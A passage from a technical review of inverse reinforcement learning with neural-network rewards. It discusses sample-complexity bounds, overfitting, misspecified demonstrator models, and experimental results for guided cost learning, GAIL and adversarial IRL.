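The reason is the assumed size of the rewards. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent numbers can be from its expected value when the numbers lie in a known range. Zhang and colleagues set the range to 1/(m(1 − γ)), which assumes no reward is larger than 1/m. At width m = 1,000, every return would then lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and a soft-optimal demonstrator would choose no action more than about 2% more often than another. All such rewards lead to almost the same behaviour, so any of them satisfies the bound without being fitted to data.

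The network can produce rewards larger than 1/m, where m is its width. With ten features and a width of 1,000, its typical reward before training is about 0.007, or seven times 1/m. If the rewards had a range of 1 at every width, the same formula would require about 74,000 demonstrations.

Even that number would be too optimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a reward chosen before seeing the data. Training chooses θ̃ to fit these demonstrations, so its likelihood tends to be higher on them than on new ones, and the corollary leaves out this overfitting error. A valid bound would have to hold for every reward the network might have learned, and would normally grow with the network's flexibility.

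### One demonstration per task

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one demonstration per robot. They compared it with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, and GAIL, which trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator. The other two baselines were f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, and IQ-Learn, which learns a Q function that implies a reward. The table shows average returns under the true reward.

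| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,593 | 5,098 | 5,344 | 5,926 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,263 | 5,075 | 5,182 | 4,920 |
| IQ-Learn | 3,546 | 5,043 | 5,134 | 4,363 |
| f-IRL | 2,994 | 4,650 | 4,483 | 4,854 |
| GAIL | 2,758 | 3,255 | 1,023 | 1,108 |
| Behaviour cloning | 21 | −2 | −14 | 760 |

The new algorithm earned between 83% and nearly 100% of the demonstrator's return and came first among the learning methods on three of the four robots. This is impressive imitation from a single demonstration, but the averages come from only three random seeds, and the asterisked IQ-Learn figures are taken from the IQ-Learn paper.

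Zhang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about reward recovery. They report no distance between the learned and true rewards, and they score the policy that trained alongside the reward rather than a new one trained on the learned reward. They left adversarial IRL out of the table because it performed poorly despite extensive tuning.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem either, because the reward network wasn't very wide (two hidden layers of 64 units), the robots' actions were continuous, and the policy trained for ten episodes between reward updates instead of taking a single step.

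### Sharper rates for linear rewards

The theory is much stronger if the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over paths and the learned one, which is the average log-probability lost by predicting with the learned reward. They prove that the avoidable part of this error falls as 1/n for n demonstrations, whereas earlier bounds fell only as 1/√n. If moves always succeed and the model is right, the error averages about d/(2n) for large n. With nine features and 100 demonstrations, that is 0.045.

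The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, but errors in directions that hardly affect behaviour count for little in their measure. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between the two short routes from A to D, and the observer knows every reward except the mud penalty. If the penalty is 1, then 100 trips give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.23. If the penalty is 10, the demonstrator almost never crosses the mud, so the same accuracy takes about 430,000 trips.

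Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate when moves always succeed and the model is correct. For any method and any point, some true weights near that point lead to a squared error of at least order d/n with probability at least one half.

These results rely on a loss that is convex and curves upwards in every direction. When a network learns its features, the loss generally has neither property. If both layers train, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the reward unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. The number of features is also no longer a good measure of how much there is to learn.

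Freezing the hidden layers and training only the last one keeps the guarantee, since the theory allows features from a pretrained network. But the guarantee is then only that training converges to the best weighted sum of those features, which may not be the true reward. If the features were the nine raw colours in Binaryworld, more demonstrations would only give a more precise estimate of a wrong reward.

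### Results for networks of finite width

The closest results for finite networks use the network to represent the demonstrator's policy rather than the reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) first estimate the policy by penalized maximum likelihood, then calculate a reward from it. They derive error bounds for policies built from sparse rectified linear networks, in which most weights are zero, provided the soft Q function is smooth.

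Smoothness is a much weaker assumption than linearity, so learning a function known only to be smooth usually takes a lot of data. In ordinary regression on nine inputs, the best possible squared error for a function with two derivatives falls as n^(−4/13), where n is the number of samples. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,800 times as much data, compared with 10 times for a linear function. In Objectworld with continuous positions, the reward jumps at a threshold distance, so the soft Q function wouldn't even be smooth.

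Belomestny and colleagues aim to recover the one reward that a least-squares criterion selects from all those that fit the policy. They state that this choice doesn't remove the ambiguity, so their bounds don't apply to the distance from the true reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also estimates the policy first. It then uses regression to find a Q function and calculates the reward that satisfies the designer's normalisation, such as a known reward for doing nothing. Its bounds have separate terms for errors in the policy and in the Q function, and they don't depend on a particular network design. This method can recover the true reward if the normalisation is correct. If doing nothing is actually worse than the designer assumed, the method will converge to a wrong reward. Neither analysis covers the 2015 approach, which trains a reward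 network through a planner.

### Overfitting and regularisation

A flexible network can fit chance variation in the demonstrations as if it reflected preference. Suppose a demonstrator is indifferent between three end states, and ten demonstrations happen to end in them 5, 3 and 2 times. Giving each state its own reward and maximising the likelihood reproduces these frequencies exactly. Compared with equal rewards, the fitted rewards raise the average log-probability of the ten demonstrations by 0.069 but lower that of new demonstrations by 0.070, because the differences between them are noise.

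Subtracting a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards reduces the loss on new demonstrations to 0.041. This works well here because the true rewards are equal. When they differ, the penalty also shrinks real differences, as it did with the counts of 7, 2 and 1.

The assumed discount factor, γ, can also limit overfitting. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that planning over a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results faster. They explain that the horizon controls how complex the policies can be. With a state-only reward and γ = 0, for example, all actions have equal value, so the model can produce only one policy. A higher γ lets more distant rewards affect each choice, so more policies become possible, including ones that fit chance patterns in the data.

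A horizon that is too short distorts the learned reward, as in Alger's script with a discount factor of 0.01. Xu and colleagues recommend learning the horizon together with the reward. They do this by cross-validation, fitting on some demonstrations and scoring on others. The horizon that scores best may still differ from the demonstrator's, and then the reward that best predicts behaviour may not be the true one.

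An experimenter can choose the network's width, penalty size and stopping time in the same way. Held-out demonstrations reveal noise like that in the 5, 3, 2 example, but they can't distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it.

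## What does the network learn when the demonstrator is not the agent assumed?

IRL infers a reward through a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. If the demonstrator doesn't behave as the model assumes (misspecification), training changes the reward to make up for the difference. A flexible network can then learn a reward that favours the demonstrator's mistakes, and more demonstrations don't help if they contain the same mistakes.

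### A mistake that looks like a preference

Suppose the demonstrator in the four-cell grid wrongly believes that a wall blocks the way to B. Its reward is unchanged, but it now goes from A through the mud in C to D. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator knows the layout has to find a reward that makes the muddy route better. A reward of −2 for B does this, because the route through B is then worth 0.9 × (−2 + 9) = 6.3, compared with 7.2 for the muddy route. An agent with this reward takes the muddy route and loses 0.9 per trip under the demonstrator's true reward.

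A linear reward with one weight for mud and one for the goal can't penalise B, so it can fit the trips only if the weight on mud is zero or positive. That weight might make the designer suspicious. A network that also receives each cell's position can penalise B alone and leave the mud at −1, so its reward looks more plausible. Testing on held-out demonstrations won't reveal the error either, because the demonstrator avoids B in those too.

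The maximum entropy model allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that allows only for random mistakes leaves open whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that wrongly assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards can do worse, because it may infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

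### Separating the reward from the planning

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who tries to learn a demonstrator's biases together with its reward can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a demonstrator by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Even an observer who knows the whole policy π can only look for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

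Every possible reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. These pairs also fit:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns π | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 otherwise | It wants to do exactly what it does |
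| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 otherwise | It dislikes everything it does |
| Does what the true planner would do for the opposite reward | −R | It wants the opposite and plans backwards |

In the last row, the two sign changes cancel, so a demonstrator that goes to D because it likes D behaves the same as one that hates D and always makes the worst choice. Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help tell these two cases apart, because the behavior is the same in all of them.

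The errors can lead to high regret. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, if any reward is possible, every policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a compatible pair can produce π with a little extra code, by running the planner on the reward. A little more code then turns π into any of the first three pairs in the table, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than those three. The last pair is about as complex as the true one, since it only adds two sign changes.

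They also argue that the true pair is more complex than the first three because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for wine or chocolate. This claim is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The proofs for the other pairs assume a programming language in which operations like changing a sign are short. One could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

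### Are modest assumptions enough?

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's preferences.

For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the last pair in the table, but not the second, which makes the demonstrator perfectly rational. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out the second pair, because its reward differs between actions in the same state. The 2015 reward network has both assumptions built in, since its fixed planner pursues the reward and its only inputs are state features. It avoids these degenerate answers, but it can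 represent a false belief about a wall only as a reward.

### Learning the planner with a network

Shah and colleagues tested a less rigid approach, in which a neural network learns the planner. They used a value iteration network, which takes a map and a reward, approximates value iteration in its layers, and outputs a policy. Backpropagation can adjust either the planner or the reward while the other stays fixed.

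The demonstrators were programs that moved through random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One was optimal and five were biased. Two of the biased ones overvalued immediate rewards, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose better actions more often than worse ones.

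Shah and colleagues tried two ways of learning the planner, both of which assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. The first used 7,000 grids with known rewards to train the planner, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second used no known rewards. It trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies.

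They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages of their results over the demonstrators:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes a noisy one | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
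| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network trained together with the rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Some of the error likely arose because the network ran only ten rounds of value iteration and so may have missed the effect of distant rewards.

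The table supports their conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. There, the exact planner did better than the learned ones even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. With noise, the exact planner scored below 9% on two of the six, and both learned planners did much better on average. The experiment doesn't include an exact planner that assumes the right amount of noise, which might have done well on the noisy demonstrators.

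The score may also understate the harm from bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent can do well in these grids just by finding the best square and staying there. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches that square reveals most of what the agent needs. The exact planner's lowest score without noise was 87.5%, for the short-sighted demonstrator, which may never go to a distant reward.

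The second method also shows how much the assumptions matter. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on an optimal agent, the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. This drop is expected from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, because without that training nothing favoured a planner that seeks reward over one that avoids it.

### Which errors in the model are harmless?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong the model of the demonstrator can be before the learned reward is wrong too. They measured the reward's error with a STARC distance, scaled so that opposite rewards are 1 apart and unrelated ones about 0.5.

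Assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the learned reward. More generally, the error is small exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the assumed model would for a reward close to the true one. One example is a soft-optimal demonstrator that slightly overestimates how unpleasant mud is.

A small difference in behaviour can correspond to a large error in the reward. An agent that slightly likes D and one that slightly dislikes it both act almost at random, so a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. Setting a minimum size for the rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist mostly of shaping, with a tiny preference added. The problem arises mainly when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent.

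### A slightly wrong discount factor

A reward that fits the demonstrations can fail under a slightly different discount factor, as the section on identifiability showed. The same problem arises when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor for the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that, for standard models of the demonstrator, any error in the discount factor allows a STARC distance of 0.5 or more between the inferred and true rewards, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes.

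They explain this with a task in which an agent can go to the end directly or through a middle state. Suppose the second leg of the detour is worth 1 and everything else 0. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.90 values the detour at 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.91 could explain its behaviour with a reward of −90.1 for the first leg and 100 for the second, since −90.1 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.9. With the demonstrator's real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth −0.1, so the agent would take the direct route.

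But the observer could also explain the behaviour with rewards of about 0.49 and 0.45, which have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. With the real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth 0.896, which is almost right. So a penalty on large rewards would make training less likely to choose a reward function that is badly wrong.

A state-only reward also limits the damage. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal with discount factor γ and the observer assumes γ′, then the reward

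r′(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1)V(s)

explains its behaviour exactly, where V is the demonstrator's soft value. Under r′ the soft value is γ/γ′ times as large, so multiplying it by γ′ gives γV, and the agent compares its actions just as before. If all the states are linked, no other state-only reward fits, apart from adding a constant. In the four-cell grid, with γ = 0.9 and the constant chosen so that A gets 0, the results are:

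| Cell | True reward | Learned, assuming γ′ = 0.91 | Learned, assuming γ′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| C | −1 | −1.00 | −1.36 |
| D | 1 | 0.98 | 2.35 |

A small error in the discount factor therefore does little harm to the reward networks in the 2015 experiments, but a large error makes them assign B a reward only because B leads to D. If D became unreachable, an agent using the rewards in the last column would go from A to B and stay there for no benefit.

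### A wrong transition model

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the transition probabilities, where an error in a single state is enough. In their example, when an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. A reward of 1 for all three moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, so the two rewards differ only by S′-redistribution. But if the agent never slips, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

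A state-only network couldn't represent these two rewards, because they depend on where the agent lands. But state-only rewards can have the same kind of error. In the imaginary wall example, the demonstrator was wrong about one move, and the observer had to lower B's reward by at least 1 to explain the result.

Both theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that most rewards might be less affected, and suggest limiting the set of possible rewards or studying errors that are likely instead of merely possible. Some experimental evidence is encouraging. Their longer paper on partial identifiability cites a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues simulated many human biases. Wrong models led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

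### People who change their minds

Exponential discounting assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Experiments suggest that people discount in a way that is closer to hyperbolic, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k. The first step of delay then reduces the weight by a larger proportion than later steps do, so a person's preference between two rewards can change as they get closer.

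Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

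The person's behavior depends on how they plan. A naive person doesn't expect to change their mind, so they buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys it. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting sees the naive person pay for a membership and leave. This is optimal only if the reward for buying is zero or positive, so the observer infers such a reward, although the true reward is −1. An assistant that acts on the inferred reward might buy the person more memberships.

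Even an observer who knows the right discounting rule can't always infer what the person would do if their preferences stayed consistent. Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of all three types and assumed that the observer knows both the type and the rule. They proved that for every true reward, another reward leads to the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds in any task with a limited number of steps where actions have some effect, unless γ equals the weight of a reward one step away, which is 0.5 in the gym example. Even when they are equal, the problem arises in some tasks because the weights differ at longer delays. The proof allows rewards that depend on the action and the next state, so it doesn't rule out better results for state-only rewards.

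### Learning from examples with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using tasks whose rewards are already known. One part of the network summarises a set of demonstrations, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. If demonstrators always reach 10 centimetres to the left of what they want, the network can learn to correct for this without a theory of why they do it.

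For each training task, the method needs demonstrations and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. These states don't have to come from the demonstrations, but they should cover everywhere that an agent trained on the learned reward might go. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the prediction converges to the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. The proof assumes a suitable network, continuous rewards, and new tasks and demonstrators drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. The method therefore relies on the training examples to resolve the ambiguity between reward and planner, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a new kind of demonstrator.

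They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with programs as demonstrators. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrators only gestured towards the goal. The score was 1 minus the ratio of the object's average distance from the goal to its starting distance. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward and about zero for three imitation methods. In another test, the demonstrator always reached for the wrong place, but policies trained on the inferred rewards were still nearly optimal.

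The imitation methods had no labelled rewards and treated the demonstrations as attempts at the task, so they were bound to fail here. The comparison shows how valuable the labels are, but it doesn't show that the method using them makes better use of ordinary demonstrations.

The amount of labelled data needed depended heavily on the task:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Score, reaching | Score, picking up and placing |
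|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The rewards were non-linear and included a sudden bonus for success, so the results show that a network can learn a sharp reward when it has labels. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that the choice of labelled states was crucial. If the sample missed regions the new policy might explore, the network could mistakenly give high rewards there, and the policy could get stuck collecting them.

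Labels are easy to get in a simulator, where a program can calculate the reward of any state. For people with unstated goals, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest asking others to label the goals or rewards, or estimating them from speech and facial expressions. Those labels may contain errors, which the network would learn to reproduce.

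## How well are rewards recovered in large environments and language models?

Researchers have used learned rewards to train good policies for robots, mazes and a simple video game, but the same methods failed on other tasks that look only a little harder. Most of these experiments scored only the policy, not how close the learned reward was to the true one. Two studies from 2026 did measure this and found correlations between 0.67 and 0.91.

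### Replacing exact visits with samples

The 2015 reward network calculates the expected visits m(s) by planning over every state with known transition probabilities. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With only ten values for each variable, that makes 10¹⁴ states, which is too many to plan over. The transition probabilities are also usually unknown, because nobody has an exact model of how a plate scrapes against a rack.

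Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples. (They write about costs, which are rewards with the sign changed.) The robot runs its current policy and records the paths. The policy doesn't produce paths with the probabilities that the maximum entropy model requires, so each path ζ gets an importance weight,

w(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ)

where q(ζ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces it. The average weight estimates Z, and the expected visits are approximately

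m(s) ≈ Σ w(ζ) n(s, ζ) / Σ w(ζ)

with both sums over the sampled paths. Training then continues as before.

Consider the two short routes in the four-cell grid, with a total reward of 1 through B and 0 through the mud. Under the model, the demonstrator chooses B on 73% of these trips. Suppose the sampling policy chooses the mud 90% of the time, and ten sampled trips include one through B and nine through the mud. The weights are e/0.1 = 27.2 and 1/0.9 = 1.11, so the weighted share of trips through B is

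27.2 / (27.2 + 9 × 1.11) = 73%.

The weights correct the sampler's bias, but the estimate is unreliable. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten trips goes through B, in which case the estimated share is 0. If two do, the estimate is 86%.

An ideal sampler would choose paths in proportion to exp(R). Every weight would then equal Z, which is e + 1 = 3.72 here, and unweighted counts would be enough. So Finn and colleagues alternate between updating the reward and training the sampling policy on it, with a bonus for entropy. In a toy task where they knew the true distribution of paths, recovering it required both the weights and the entropy bonus.

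Small batches of samples caused another problem. If no sampled path resembles a demonstration, the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without raising the estimate of Z, so the estimated likelihood can grow without limit. Finn and colleagues therefore added the demonstrations to the samples. Weighting the demonstrations requires a value of q, which is unknown for a human demonstrator, so they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrated paths and used that as q.

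They also added two penalties to the training objective. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a path. The other discourages the cost from rising during a demonstration, on the assumption that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal. These penalties help to choose among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, but they favour a reward that increases with progress over one given only on arrival.

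### A reward that worked best with its own policy

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In one task it had to slide a plate into a dish rack, and in another, pour almonds into a cup it could locate only through its camera. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The team then tried two ways of getting a policy for new positions of the rack or cup, either training the policy and the reward together at the new position or freezing the reward and training a new policy on it.

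| Task and type of reward | Success, trained together | Success, new policy on frozen reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dish, network | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | – |

The last row used a cost that was quadratic in the raw inputs. That cost's failure is good evidence that the pouring task needed a more flexible reward, at least with those inputs. An earlier sampling method, which didn't adapt its sampler, succeeded on 0% of dish trials and 10% of pouring trials, even when it used a neural network.

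However, the frozen pouring reward was much less useful than the policy trained alongside it. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned costs for complex tasks account for the demonstrations only locally. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost, which is sensible when the goal is to get a robot to pour almonds rather than to recover the reward.

No true reward exists for the human demonstrations, so these tests could measure only task success. In simulated tasks, such as pushing a peg into a hole, Finn and colleagues knew the true cost because they had used it to train the demonstrator. They still scored the methods by how well the robot did the task, not by how closely the learned cost matched the true one. They also tried and failed to learn costs directly from camera pixels on the real robot, and they attribute this failure to the problem being too underdetermined.

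### Imitation without a lasting reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced GAIL, which avoids estimating Z by training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy then trains to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. In theory, training converges when the policy visits every state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does.

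During training, the discriminator rewards the policy for moving towards the demonstrator's behaviour. Once the two behave alike, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every pair, so every action earns the same reward. A new policy trained on that reward would learn nothing. In practice, training never reaches this point exactly, but whatever pattern remains in the discriminator reflects the policy's last few mistakes as well as the demonstrator's aims.

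*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) relates guided cost learning to generative adversarial training. The resulting method uses a discriminator that judges whole paths and contains an explicit reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this method on four simulated control tasks in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it was effective only on the simplest, a pendulum. They found that a discriminator that judges whole paths easily overfits, and built a version that judges single steps.

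### How adversarial IRL keeps the reward

Their method, adversarial IRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The network learns only f. The program fills in π(a | s), the probability of the action under the current policy.

Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 70% of the time in a certain state, and the policy takes it 20% of the time. If both visit the state equally often, the chance that a recorded example of the action came from the demonstrator is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 78%. The best discriminator therefore has exp(f) = 0.7. The policy trains on the reward

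ln D − ln(1 − D) = f(s, a) − ln π(a | s),

which is ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 here, so it learns to take the action more often. (Another passage in the paper prints this formula with the sign reversed.) When the policy also reaches 70%, D is 0.5 and the training signal is 0, just as in GAIL. But f is still ln 0.7 = −0.36, and for an action that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time it is ln 0.1 = −2.30. So f survives the end of the contest.

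f is only the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Used as a reward, it gives an agent no reason to plan (see the section on identifiability). For an optimal demonstrator in the four-cell grid, the corresponding reward is 0 for the best action in each cell and negative for the rest. In A, it is 0 for going right, −0.81 for staying and −0.9 for going down. If someone walls off B, an agent with this reward pushes against the wall forever, because that still earns 0, while going down to take the muddy route earns −0.9.

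Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so h can account for where the demonstrator is heading while g represents only the reward. In the grid, one solution is for g to be the true reward of each cell, (0, 0, −1, 1), and for h to be the cell's value, (8.1, 9, 8, 10). For going down from A, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 8.1 = −0.9, which is correct. After training, the user discards h and keeps g. An agent given only g goes through the mud when B is walled off.

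Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and g receives only the state.
- Moves always succeed.
- The available moves link all the states (see the section on identifiability), which makes it possible to separate a function of the current state from a function of the next.
- The demonstrator is soft-optimal, and training reaches the optimum of the contest.

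The last condition is the hardest to check, because training two networks against each other may cycle or stall, and a policy that looks good doesn't prove that the training has converged.

### Adversarial IRL against a true reward

Fu and colleagues first used small random tasks with 16 states and four actions, where state 0 had a reward of 1 and the other states had none. They plotted the learned and true rewards, shifted by constants to have the same average. The state-only version matched the true reward, while the version that also received the action learned a shaped one. When they then changed the transition probabilities, a policy optimal for the state-only reward did as well as one optimal for the true reward, but a policy optimal for the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

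This experiment is direct evidence of recovery and includes a test in a new environment. But the reward was as simple as possible, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can learn a rule that combines features.

Their larger tests measured only the true return of new policies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the wall had moved. In the second, the experimenters shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which then had to run. The table shows averages over five runs.

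| What the agent received | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-path version, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy, copied unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the damaged Ant, it earned only 41% of the true reward's return, but the robot still learned a new way to move, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. None of the other methods moved it forwards. The versions in the second and third rows differ only in whether the reward network sees the action, so the gap between their results supports the theory.

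Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance on HalfCheetah. With no change to the environment, the policy trained alongside the state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. One possible reason is that a state-only reward can't penalize the actions themselves.

Others have had less success with the method. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, new policies trained on rewards from state-only adversarial IRL did badly even before the wall moved, perhaps because of too little tuning. Someone without access to the true reward would have had trouble noticing the problem, because the policies trained alongside the learned rewards did well.

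### Video games

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) applied adversarial IRL to games where the input is the screen. After the usual preprocessing, an Atari game has 28,224 input values, compared with 376 for Humanoid, one of the most complex simulated robots in common use. The rewards also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing.

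Demonstrations from good players can also be hard to learn from. A driver may avoid an obstacle by swerving sometimes left and sometimes right. If the network gives both directions a similar reward in similar situations, the new policy may swerve too little either way and crash. The reward needs a sharp boundary between the two directions.

Their first version used adversarial IRL with convolutional networks and little else. They then made three changes:

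1. They trained the discriminator on samples from many earlier policies, not just the latest 1,024 steps. With too few samples it can memorise them, and its output then tells the policy very little.
2. They rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and standard deviation, so that the policy wasn't chasing a reward whose size kept changing. They note that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which isn't always true when the agent can end the episode.
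3. They compressed each image into a short list of numbers before giving it to the reward network. Ordinary compression networks often lost small objects such as the ball, so they designed one that assigns each pixel to one of a few classes of object.

The demonstrator was a program trained on the true game score, and each method learned from eight of its games. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the demonstrator, although results varied a lot between runs. Most of the improvement came from the larger set of samples, and compression made no difference. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the first version scored 0, the same as a random policy. The improved versions scored points, but far fewer than the demonstrator's 400 or more. They learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

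These scores are for policies trained alongside the reward. Tucker and colleagues knew the true rewards but didn't compare the learned ones with them, or train new policies on the finished rewards. The Catcher result therefore shows good imitation from screen images. The Enduro result is harder to interpret. The policy may have hit other cars because the reward didn't penalise collisions or because training was unstable.

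### Human driving

Nobody knows the true reward that human drivers follow. Wulfmeier's networks turned maps of the surroundings into cost maps for driving, and an experimenter can check whether the routes they predict match routes that people drove. Even a perfect match would leave some costs unknown. For example, drivers avoid both kerbs and walls, so their routes may give little evidence about which is worse to hit. If a planner had to choose between the two, its choice would depend on costs that had not been tested against recorded driving.

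Where there are no recorded routes, a person can check the map for obvious mistakes, such as a low cost inside a building, but this relies on their own idea of what drivers want.

### Loop-free IRL

All the methods above that learn a reward train a policy at the same time. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (September 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead learn the policy first and then calculate the reward from it.

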